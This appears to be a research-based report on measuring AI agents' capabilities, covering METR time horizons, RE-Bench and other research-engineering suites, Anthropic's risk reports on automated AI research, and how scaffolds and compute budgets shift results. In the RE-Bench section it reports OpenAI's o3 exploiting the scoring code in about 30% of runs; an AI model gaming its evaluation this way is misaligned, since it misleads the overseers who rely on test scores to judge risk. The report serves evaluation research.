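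The interval thus shows roughly how far the result might move if METR had collected a different set of similar tasks. The result can move a long way because tasks that take people equally long vary greatly in how hard they are for agents. METR first put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The METR note says its author had no idea whether the true value was three and a half hours or six and a half. If a regulator had set a limit of eight hours, this measurement could not have shown with any confidence whether the model was above or below it.

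For the strongest models, part of the interval lies beyond the longest task in the suite. Cotra gives the upper end for Claude Opus 4.6 as 66 hours, which is more than twice the length of that task and therefore comes from extending the curve. In May 2026, METR warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the suite it was then using.

The interval doesn't account for errors in the human times, because the bootstrap treats each time as exact. ErnestScribbler found that including this uncertainty widens the intervals by only 14%. A systematic error would have a larger effect. If the people METR timed were all unusually fast, or all unusually slow, by about as much as individuals typically differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3.

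Comparisons between agents are more dependable than the individual figures, because all the agents attempt the same tasks and an easy suite raises every horizon together. Time horizons are therefore better suited to the EU Code of Practice's comparison of a new model with an earlier, safe one than to an absolute limit in hours. Even in comparisons, the note for METR advises against caring whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

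### Common misreadings

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. The agent can still fail at shorter tasks, and in the worked example it fails three in ten of the half-hour tasks. Its chance of success can also differ between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR looked at GPT-5 on tasks close to its 50% horizon, which take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded on every run for about a third of these tasks, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would therefore help with some tasks, but probably not with those it had always failed.

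For much practical work, a 50% success rate is far too low. The note for METR mentions tasks that are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are costly or hard to spot. So a 99% horizon would be very useful.

The formula will produce a 99% horizon, but the result is close to meaningless. For the agent in the example, it gives about 3 seconds with a slope of 0.6 and 73 seconds with a slope of 1. The present suites cannot settle which is right. According to an estimate in the note for METR, that would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, whereas the January 2026 suite had 228 tasks in total. With fewer tasks, the suite could easily lack the kind that causes an agent to fail in real use.

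Measuring a 99% horizon would also require tasks with almost no faults. If 2% of the tasks were broken or unfair, even a perfect agent would score only 98%, and the estimated 99% horizon of every model would be zero. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, but this is an extrapolation.

### The original result

Kwa and colleagues applied the method to 12 leading models released between 2019 and 2025. GPT-2, the oldest, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the release date. On this fit, the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 166 to 240 days, and the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days.

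This rate of growth is much more certain than any single horizon. If METR had overestimated all human times by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. Across all of ErnestScribbler's variations, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, but this remained untested for lack of data. If it did, the times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, which could change the growth rate.

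Kwa and colleagues also projected that, if the trend continued, AI systems would reach a 50% horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. They noted that progress seemed to have sped up since 2024, which would make the date earlier. METR later measured a doubling time of 131 days on the larger suite for models released since 2023. One of METR's two estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol already exceeds 167 hours, though neither estimate is robust.

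## What do AI research-engineering tasks test, and how do developers use them?

A time horizon combines results from many kinds of technical work, so an agent can have a long one without being especially good at AI research. Testers also use research-engineering suites to judge whether AI could speed up its own development. These suites contain only work that AI developers do, such as making a training script run faster or repairing a damaged model.

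### The seven tasks in RE-Bench

Wijk, Lin, Becker and colleagues at METR introduced the best-known public suite in *RE-Bench* (2024). It has seven tasks, which they call environments. In each, a person or an agent is given a computer, usually with powerful graphics processors (GPUs), and tries to get the best possible result within a time limit.

| Environment | Task | What determines the score |
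|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Speed up a script that trains a language model, without changing what it does | Running time |
| Optimize a Kernel | Write a fast GPU program for one mathematical operation | Running time |
| Fix Embedding | Repair a language model after someone has scrambled the layer that turns text into numbers | The model's prediction error |
| Scaling Law Experiment | Use small experiments to predict the best way to train a larger model | Quality of the prediction |
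| Restricted Architecture MLM | Build a language model without common operations such as division | The model's prediction error |
| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | Train a small, old model to answer questions | How often another model prefers its answers |
| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontests | Build a scaffold that helps GPT-3.5 solve programming problems | Share of problems solved |

None of these tasks has a point at which it is finished, so the scores are continuous. To make them comparable, Wijk and colleagues set the starting code at 0 and a strong solution prepared in advance, the reference solution, at 1:

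score = (result − start) / (reference − start)

The formula uses logarithms for running times. Suppose a script takes 300 seconds at the start and 100 seconds in the reference solution. Cutting the time to 173 seconds earns 0.5, and cutting it to 33 seconds earns 2. An agent can therefore get credit for partial progress and can score higher than a good human solution.

### Agents led at two hours, people at 32

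For the human baseline, 61 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. They scored above zero in 82% of the attempts and matched or beat the reference solution in 24%. So the tasks were hard but feasible, and could measure agents both weaker and stronger than a typical expert.

Wijk and colleagues then compared human experts with agents built on leading models of the time, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview. With a total of two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the best agents, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent.

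The fourfold lead is less impressive than it sounds, because many people were still getting to know the code after two hours and had achieved very little. The longer budgets combined several separate attempts and counted only the best. For people, the 32-hour result was the best of four eight-hour attempts rather than one 32-hour attempt. Agents' budgets went into many short runs, which usually produced better results than a few long ones.

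The comparison with human experts favoured the agents in one respect, because a program could score every attempt, which made it easy to pick the best. A researcher who has to decide which of 60 half-finished ideas is promising has no such program. The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person. One agent wrote a faster GPU program than any of the experts did, though people gained more from additional time than agents did.

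Real research also involves larger codebases, vaguer goals and projects that last much longer than a day. RE-Bench tests whether an agent can improve something that already has a numerical measure, not whether it can choose what to improve.

### From a human lead to a near-complete pass rate

Agents soon got better at these tasks and at cheating on them. In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had exploited the scoring in about 30% of its RE-Bench runs, compared with under 1% on HCAST. A likely reason for the difference is that the agents could often see the RE-Bench scoring code.

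By early 2026, AI agents had largely closed the gap with humans given eight hours. METR kept five of the seven tasks for its time-horizon suite and set each task's pass mark at the average score of people who had spent about eight hours on it. Claude Opus 4.5 passed one task every time, but its pass rates on the other four were 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%. Its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, passed three of those four every time and the fourth 86% of the time.

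All the tasks are public, so Opus 4.6 could have seen them in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thought the results looked legitimate. The model was also strong on other tasks that involve optimising a number.

On METR's pass-or-fail count, then, RE-Bench can hardly distinguish between agents as good as Opus 4.6 and better ones. But an agent can pass by matching the average expert, who usually did worse than the reference solution, and the continuous scale can still measure improvement beyond that level. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives an average human-normalised RE-Bench score of 1.27, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. DeepMind used this score to judge that the model had not reached its alert threshold for machine-learning research, which was higher still.

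### Competitions, papers and private tasks

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) uses many more human results without hiring anyone to produce them. It collects 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a given dataset, and places each agent's entry on the contest's original leaderboard. The main result is the share of contests in which the agent would have won at least a bronze medal, which was 16.9% for the best combination of model and scaffold in 2024. The comparison group is large and skilled, but its members did not work under controlled conditions or to a common time limit. The contests also provide a clean dataset and a fixed measure of success, which most researchers at an AI company do not have.

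*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe, Sherburn and colleagues, 2025), also from OpenAI, tests something closer to the whole research process. For each of 20 machine-learning papers, an agent must reproduce the main results from scratch, without the original code. With help from the papers' authors, the team broke the work down into 8,316 small requirements, such as implementing a method correctly or running a certain experiment. A language model checks each requirement, because expert grading would be slow and expensive. The best agent in the original study averaged 21%. On a subset of three papers, doctoral students and graduates in machine learning reached 41% after 48 hours of work, while OpenAI's o1 reached 27%. Partial credit makes the scores informative even when no agent can reproduce a whole paper, but the scores also depend partly on how accurately the language model grades.

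Developers combine public test suites with private ones based on their own work. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the report on tests and risks that the company published with the model, includes results from the public suites MLE-bench and PaperBench. It also includes tests in which the model tries to reproduce code changes made by OpenAI's staff, or to explain 20 research and engineering problems that each delayed a major project by at least a day. OpenAI uses these results to judge whether a model has reached "High" capability in self-improvement, which it defines as helping each of its researchers as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would.

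Private tasks are less likely to leak into training data, and they resemble the work the company is worried AI could automate. But outsiders cannot repeat them or judge how hard they are.

Anthropic's internal suite resembles RE-Bench, but it converts results into the time a human expert would need. In one task, the agent speeds up a GPU program, and Anthropic estimated that an expert would take 40 hours to make it 300 times as fast. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a best speed-up of 427 times. The model had already passed most of Anthropic's thresholds for autonomous work, so the tests could no longer support a claim that it was too limited to be dangerous.

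### Asking the staff

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to being able to fully automate research and development (R&D) in AI or other key fields. With those tests saturated, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools.

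The lowest probability employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as less than 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was one in a thousand. METR therefore thought the survey could not show that the risk was very low, and recommended adding an option for less than 1%.

Five of the 16 people initially gave answers that implied a greater chance. Anthropic asked these five to clarify their answers, but not those whose answers were reassuring. It reported that each of the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One never answered the question directly, and METR (2026) objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no. Anthropic also told employees in the survey's introduction that it would use the survey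 to rule the higher risk level in or out, and one heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". METR found no sign of strong pressure on anyone, though it had seen only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

METR also doubted that people can judge such things well, because its earlier experiments had found that developers are poor at estimating AI's effect on their own productivity. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed that the risk was very low because of its own evaluation results and because people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a field of research. A developer deciding whether to release a new model does not yet have evidence from months of use.

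### Capability indices and records of use

Anthropic's next *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers models up to 15 July and includes an updated threshold for automated AI research. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, notes that Anthropic still rated the risk low, but less confidently because its best task-based tests had saturated.

More of the evidence now came from a capability index. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic tracks how fast its own version, the AECI, rises from one model to the next. An unusually steep rise could be a sign that AI is speeding up the company's research.

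Anthropic still used some task-based tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes one that estimates how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Claude Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased system that the company calls Model 2 scored 62.8%. On the AECI, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, about a month's worth of progress. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and did not try to give it a broad range of other skills. If so, the AECI would have missed much of an improvement that mattered for research and that the specialised test detected.

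Records of internal use are a weaker source of evidence. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's software as in 2024, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

In September, Anthropic again judged the risk to be low. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that the model remained well below the company's human researchers and engineers, and that any acceleration of the company's research was in line with current trends. It adds that METR's test findings were consistent with this assessment.

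### METR's November reviews

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. They also saw internal training metrics and benchmark scores for unreleased models, but did not request or receive access to those models to run their own tests.

On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Both judgements can be right because the threshold concerns how fast AI is progressing, and a company can cross it well before a catastrophe becomes likely.

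According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress in overall capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. It also requires that automation, rather than more computing power or other inputs, plausibly be the cause.

Anthropic's public report in August acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. METR could also read the private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly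 two" would have been more informative than "less than two", which seems fair because nobody can measure the pace of AI research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2.

METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled comes from a companion assessment of the situation in October. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as the baseline. METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. According to Brinsa, this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4.

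Part of the result depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that the results from public models alone would also fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the current acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but this was a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. In informal polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

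A twelvefold gain for individuals and a doubling for the company could both be true. In a rough calculation, Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, reasons that doubling the overall pace of progress requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast, because growth in computing power also contributes. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must become four to nine times as productive, which is the square of the required speed-up in algorithms. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the estimate to perhaps ten times. This is close to the tenfold speed-up of researchers that METR treated as a danger in 2025, but each step rests on a simple economic model that could easily be wrong.

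Cotra concludes that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Anthropic has said only, in a securities filing, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and did not declare it met when it released Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026) disputes that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold depends largely on the baseline. The threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much, but METR compared recent progress with a period that may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. The acceleration would be smaller if measured against a faster period.

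Outsiders have little chance of settling this, because Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. According to Bot Mutiny, it removed important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to describe where redactions mattered. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that other laboratories could use them to go faster. That is a serious argument for anyone who thinks faster AI progress is dangerous.

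### Outdated suites or just easy tasks?

One explanation for the move away from fixed suites is that they don't measure how fast a company's research is progressing, which developers now need to know. METR had raised this problem in the spring. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the research direction, progress could speed up enormously without AI having fully automated research. Testing a single agent on a single task, however hard, doesn't measure the pace of a whole company, which also depends on the supply of computing power, on hiring and on which ideas people choose to pursue.

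But much of the evidence suggests that the tasks had become too easy. Google DeepMind still found RE-Bench scores informative after METR's pass mark had stopped separating the best agents. Anthropic's researcher-substitution test showed a clear difference between two strong models when the company's older tests had saturated. In the spring, METR's own evaluations did more than the staff survey to persuade METR that Opus 4.6 was not dangerous.

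The AECI summarizes results on fixed benchmarks, so Anthropic still depends on them. Bot Mutiny reports METR's warning that these benchmarks are increasingly saturated too. If nobody writes harder ones, the index will eventually have the same problem as the suites it was meant to replace.

Human baselines for harder tasks require a lot of expert time, though. Each attempt at a month-long research project takes an expert at least a month, and several new models may come out before the results are ready. Developers who use surveys and usage records instead do so partly to avoid this work and delay.

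Task suites are still the better way to show that an agent cannot yet do research engineering, as long as it fails some of the tasks. Once an agent passes them all, the developer also needs evidence about the pace of its own research. Article 55 requires standardised protocols, and the replacements used so far fit that requirement less well than the suites do. Another laboratory could run RE-Bench, but it could not repeat a survey of 16 Anthropic employees or recalculate an estimate based on redacted data.

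## How much do the results depend on the scaffold and the computing budget?

A laboratory repeating a RE-Bench test has to choose a scaffold for the model and decide how many tokens and hours to allow. Testers make these choices differently, and the same model can get very different scores as a result. METR has found little difference between its own scaffolds and commercial ones. Other researchers have found larger effects, and some of the largest came from computing budgets. One could argue that the evaluations are too unstable for legal use if their results depend this much on testers' choices.

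### How a scaffold raises or lowers a score

If the scaffold shortens a long record badly, the model can lose a requirement it read an hour earlier. Tools also affect the results, since some scaffolds show the model exactly which lines changed after an edit, so it can notice a mistake immediately. A scaffold can also retry a command that failed because of a temporary technical problem, make the model check its work before submitting, or delegate parts of the task to sub-agents, which are copies of the model with their own instructions.

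Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested several of these features together in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. They gave GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in open-source software, and ran each model twice in each of three scaffolds. The simplest scaffold did not shorten the context, retry failed calls or check anything. The second kept only relevant material in the context, described the tools more briefly and retried failed calls. The third also checked every step, checked for repeated loops and could return to an earlier state. From the simplest scaffold to the fullest, the pass rate rose by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.1 and by 8.5 for each of the other two models.

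Some scaffolds cause failures unrelated to the model's ability. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from HAL, a project that runs many models through the same testing software. The instructions for a set of web-research tasks required agents to return a blank answer if they could not find the information, but the scaffold required them to return an answer anyway and mark it as a failure in a separate field. Some models then submitted their explanation for not answering, which counted as a wrong answer.

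Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found a more serious fault in the records of 58 failed runs by one multi-agent system. The model provider's content filter had stopped 26 of these runs, and the scaffold had then issued a final answer that no agent had written, so a tester who saw only the scores would have blamed the agents.

### METR's two comparisons

METR mostly uses two scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. In ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result, and repeats. Triframe adds three stages before each action. One sub-agent suggests a strategy, several others propose actions in parallel, and several more compare the proposals. The scaffold then carries out only the highest-rated proposal. In METR's preliminary measurements, GPT-5 did better with Triframe, but Claude Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct.

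The first comparison dates from January 2026, when METR moved from Vivaria, its own testing software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The scaffolds changed somewhat in the move, and METR ran five models on its original task suite under both systems.

| Model | 50% horizon under Vivaria | 50% horizon under Inspect | Significant difference in success rates? |
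|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes | No |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes | No |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes | No |

The last column comes from a paired t-test, which compares a model's success rates task by task and so removes the effect of some tasks being harder than others. The difference was significant only for GPT-4o and o3, which both did better under Vivaria. METR took this as reasonable evidence that these two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts.

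The 17% fall for o3 was significant while the 34% rise for Sonnet 4.5 was not, probably because a few long tasks can move the fitted curve a long way while hardly changing the average success rate. The o3 difference did not appear on METR's larger suite, where o3's horizon was 116 minutes under Vivaria and 119 under Inspect.

In February METR tried two commercial scaffolds, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Codex is a simple loop like ReAct with a better tool for editing files. Claude Code can also start sub-agents to search code or plan. Both have much longer prompts than METR's scaffolds, with advice to keep to-do lists. Each company has tuned its scaffold for its own models.

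METR compared the horizons by resampling its data, as it does for its confidence intervals. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. At the usual level of significance, one scaffold would have had to win in about 97.5% of the samples. Neither difference was therefore significant, although this does not prove that the scaffolds are equally good.

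Opus 4.5 had eight million tokens per attempt and GPT-5 had 16 million. Because Claude Code's results had not clearly levelled off at eight million, METR repeated the test with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary horizon barely changed. The records showed some problems specific to the commercial scaffolds. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, although there was no user. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code reached the last item of its plan, identified its solution as poor and submitted it anyway.

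This result surprised people who use the commercial products. In late 2025, programmers noticed a jump in what AI could do for them, and many credited Claude Code and Codex as much as the models. If they were right, METR's tests, which use simple scaffolds, would understate what AI can do for customers. METR's staff replied that they had tried the commercial scaffolds on several earlier models and seen no major improvement. They added that people mostly use these products interactively and often check in on the work, while the models in METR's tests get no human help.

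According to the reply, both observations could be true because a good interface can make a person working with an agent far more productive without making the agent better on its own. But METR tested only two models, which newer ones have since overtaken, and it admitted that its adaptations of the commercial scaffolds were still rough. It also used the general GPT-5 rather than the version OpenAI had trained for coding. That version might have done much better in Codex, though METR doubted that its time horizon would have more than doubled.

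### Why other studies disagree

On a different test, SWE-bench Pro, the same model gained a good deal from Claude Code. Zhang and colleagues cite a public leaderboard for this harder set of software tasks, where Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. METR's formula can roughly convert this gain into a change in horizon. If all the tasks were about equally long, the horizon would be between 1.5 times as long (for a slope of 1) and 1.9 times as long (for a slope of 0.6). The leaderboard was not a controlled experiment, so the two set-ups may have differed in other ways.

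HAL provides better evidence, because it used the same software for 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues compared a general-purpose scaffold with a specialised one on three benchmarks, but discarded the results from one because the specialised scaffold contained examples from the test. On the other two, the specialised scaffold won 11 of 12 comparisons on a small version of SWE-bench Verified and 9 of 12 on a test of reproducing published research. Some of the gaps were large. According to Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 46% on the software tasks with the specialised scaffold and 12% with the general one, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% and 34%.

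Zhang and colleagues argue that, among leading models on long tasks, the scaffold often matters more than the model. In their experiment, changing the model within one scaffold moved scores by only 2.5 to 5 points, and scaffolds accounted for 7.8 times as much variance as models. The ranking of two models also reversed between scaffolds in six of nine possible comparisons.

These results depend heavily on the study's design. The study used three models that were close together on a coding leaderboard and included a deliberately bare scaffold, so the scaffolds were bound to differ more than the models. Three of the six reversals also depend on a half-point gap in one of the scaffolds, and chance alone can produce larger gaps. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6 points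 depending on which run they picked.

When the models compared vary more widely, the choice of model affects results more than the choice of scaffold. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that, across many benchmarks, the spread between models was 5.2 times the spread between scaffolds. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports on three models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The task accounted for 32% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the model for 2.7% and the scaffold for 0.3%. The scaffold mattered more for one model, Inkling, which scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one scaffold than in the other two.

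The choice of scaffold also affects which model does best more on some benchmarks than on others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports agreement between scaffolds of 0.852 on a test of reproducing research but only 0.151 on a test of using websites, though the second figure is very uncertain (interval 0.004 to 0.577). In HAL's results, Claude models did better with one web-browsing scaffold and OpenAI's models with another, which suggests one cause of the disagreement on web tasks.

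Adding agents is a riskier change. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, with the same tools, prompts and total computing budget. Teams performed anywhere from 80.8% better to 70% worse than a single agent. The best result came from financial analysis, which a coordinating agent could divide into parts, and the worst from a planning game in which each step depended on the previous ones. Because the budget was fixed, the agents in a team had to share it and use some of it to communicate. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent wherever the single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time.

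The studies are easier to reconcile if we separate bad scaffolds from good ones. A scaffold that suits the model or the task poorly can lower a score by dozens of points. Differences among competent scaffolds are usually much smaller, and a simple one may be enough. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes a single-agent loop, with small adjustments for each family of models, that matched or beat published scores in 61 of 66 cases, allowing for statistical error. The comparison included models as recent as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6, so it also gives some evidence that METR's finding still holds for newer models.

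Scaffolds with similar pass rates can use very different numbers of tokens. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, two models in three scaffolds had pass rates within 8 points of each other, but the tokens they used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. This difference affects only the bill unless the budget is tight, in which case the less efficient scaffold runs out of tokens first and gets a lower score.

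### Tokens, hours and hardware

AISI has studied budgets most systematically. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks, all in one ReAct-style scaffold. The agents had far larger budgets than usual and could submit answers repeatedly. When the context filled up, the model summarised the earlier material and continued. Each model made ten attempts per task, and in half of them it was told whether each submission was correct.

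| Benchmark | Upper end of usual budget | Extended budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 7.3 million tokens | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |

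The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 tasks. Budgets also matter on the two software benchmarks, even though the gains there were small. Testers already allow a lot of tokens for them, and AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research, reports that raising the budget from one to ten million tokens improved performance on them by about 25%.

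A task counted as solved if any submission was correct. This scoring was generous, because in real use people may not be able to tell which of several answers is right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks, but the effects of larger budgets did not change.

The most important finding on time horizons comes from cybersecurity, where AISI estimated the 80% horizon of leading models at roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. AISI also estimated that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week's work. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those tasks determine a strong model's horizon.

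The horizon rose only sevenfold when the token budget rose 20-fold. If tokens had been the only limit, the horizon would have risen roughly 20-fold or more, so lack of ability must also have stopped many of the attempts. The 14-hour figure is also uncertain because it exceeds the longest task in this suite, which takes a person 12 hours. AISI found elsewhere that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all its longest tasks within 2.5 million tokens, so it needed longer tasks more than larger budgets to measure those two models.

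METR's tests started from a higher budget, which may be why raising it to 32 million tokens made so little difference. METR also used different tasks and models, so the two results do not conflict.

Time limits can make a slow agent look incapable. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared scaffolds on Terminal-Bench and found that more than half of the failed runs had run out of time. GPT-5.4 scored 20 points lower in one scaffold than in another, but the gap closed when both had more time. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, a 30-point gap shrank to five points.

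Even the computers that run the test affect the score. According to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench with six different allowances of computing resources, and scores differed by 6 points between the most and least generous. Increasing resources to about three times the specified amount mostly prevented crashes that the agent didn't cause. Increasing them further helped agents solve tasks they could not otherwise have solved. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* attributes shifts of 5 to 10 points on the same benchmark to each of several such factors, including the speed of the servers running the model and how many tests share a machine.

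### Does this rule out a legal yardstick?

The argument against legal use has two premises:

1. The result of a long-horizon evaluation changes with the scaffold, the computing budget and the hardware.
2. A legal yardstick must be stable, so that competent testers who examine the same model get about the same result.
3. Therefore, long-horizon evaluations cannot serve as a legal yardstick.

The first premise is true, although the effect ranges from almost nothing to dozens of points. The second is reasonable only if it refers to testers working under the same conditions. Air pollution measurements also depend on the conditions, so German emission values come with reference conditions. If a protocol can fix the conditions of an agent test, the conclusion does not follow.

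The argument is valid against a score reported on its own. If a rule set a limit of ten hours without specifying a budget, AISI's leading models would count as safe at 2.5 million tokens and dangerous at 50 million, but Article 55 sets no such limit.

Testers already fix the conditions. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench gives every task the same eight-hour limit. To set the computing resources, its maintainers first ran the tasks with far more than they needed, then chose a level that no longer affected the results. Users must rerun the tests when the first part of the version number changes, but they only need to regrade the old runs when the second part changes. Zhang and colleagues accept a fixed scaffold as one valid way to compare models, provided that testers disclose details such as its tools, limits and retry rules.

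A fixed scaffold, however, can favor some models over others. METR would probably have put GPT-5 at a disadvantage if it had used only ReAct, and Opus 4.5 if it had used only Triframe. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring results from at least two scaffolds, which *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends for evaluating the model itself.

A more serious objection is that a fixed set-up soon understates what new models can do. The evidence for this is strong for computing budgets. AISI found that newer models gain more from additional tokens. Among models released over the past year, the horizon trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A protocol that stayed at 2.5 million would have missed much of the progress, and could also fail the EU Code of Practice's requirement of state-of-the-art elicitation.

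The evidence is weaker for scaffolds. METR's simple loop performed about as well as Claude Code, and the loop in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* performed about as well as most published results. A well-made simple scaffold therefore seems to go out of date more slowly than a token limit. It could still miss an advance in scaffolding, and Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* argues that measuring the frontier requires using leading products such as Claude Code, even though this makes results harder to reproduce.

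A protocol can deal with both problems by prescribing a procedure instead of fixed settings. A provider could run a simple public scaffold, so that others can compare the results, and then its strongest scaffold. With each, it would raise the budget until the score stopped rising. AISI is working on a rule of this kind, which it calls "minimum informative budgets". An outsider could check whether the provider had followed the procedure, even if the settings had changed from the year before.

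Raising the budget until the score levels off would be expensive, and the score may not level off. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, seven models attacked simulated computer networks, and their performance kept improving with larger budgets, with no plateau. A test that ends while the score is still rising gives only a lower bound on ability, which cannot show that a model is safe. The protocol would then need another stopping point, such as the amount a well-funded attacker could plausibly spend. As tokens become cheaper, the same money buys more of them, so testers would have to keep raising the token limit even if the scaffold never changed.

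## How far have changes of tasks and statistics moved the results?

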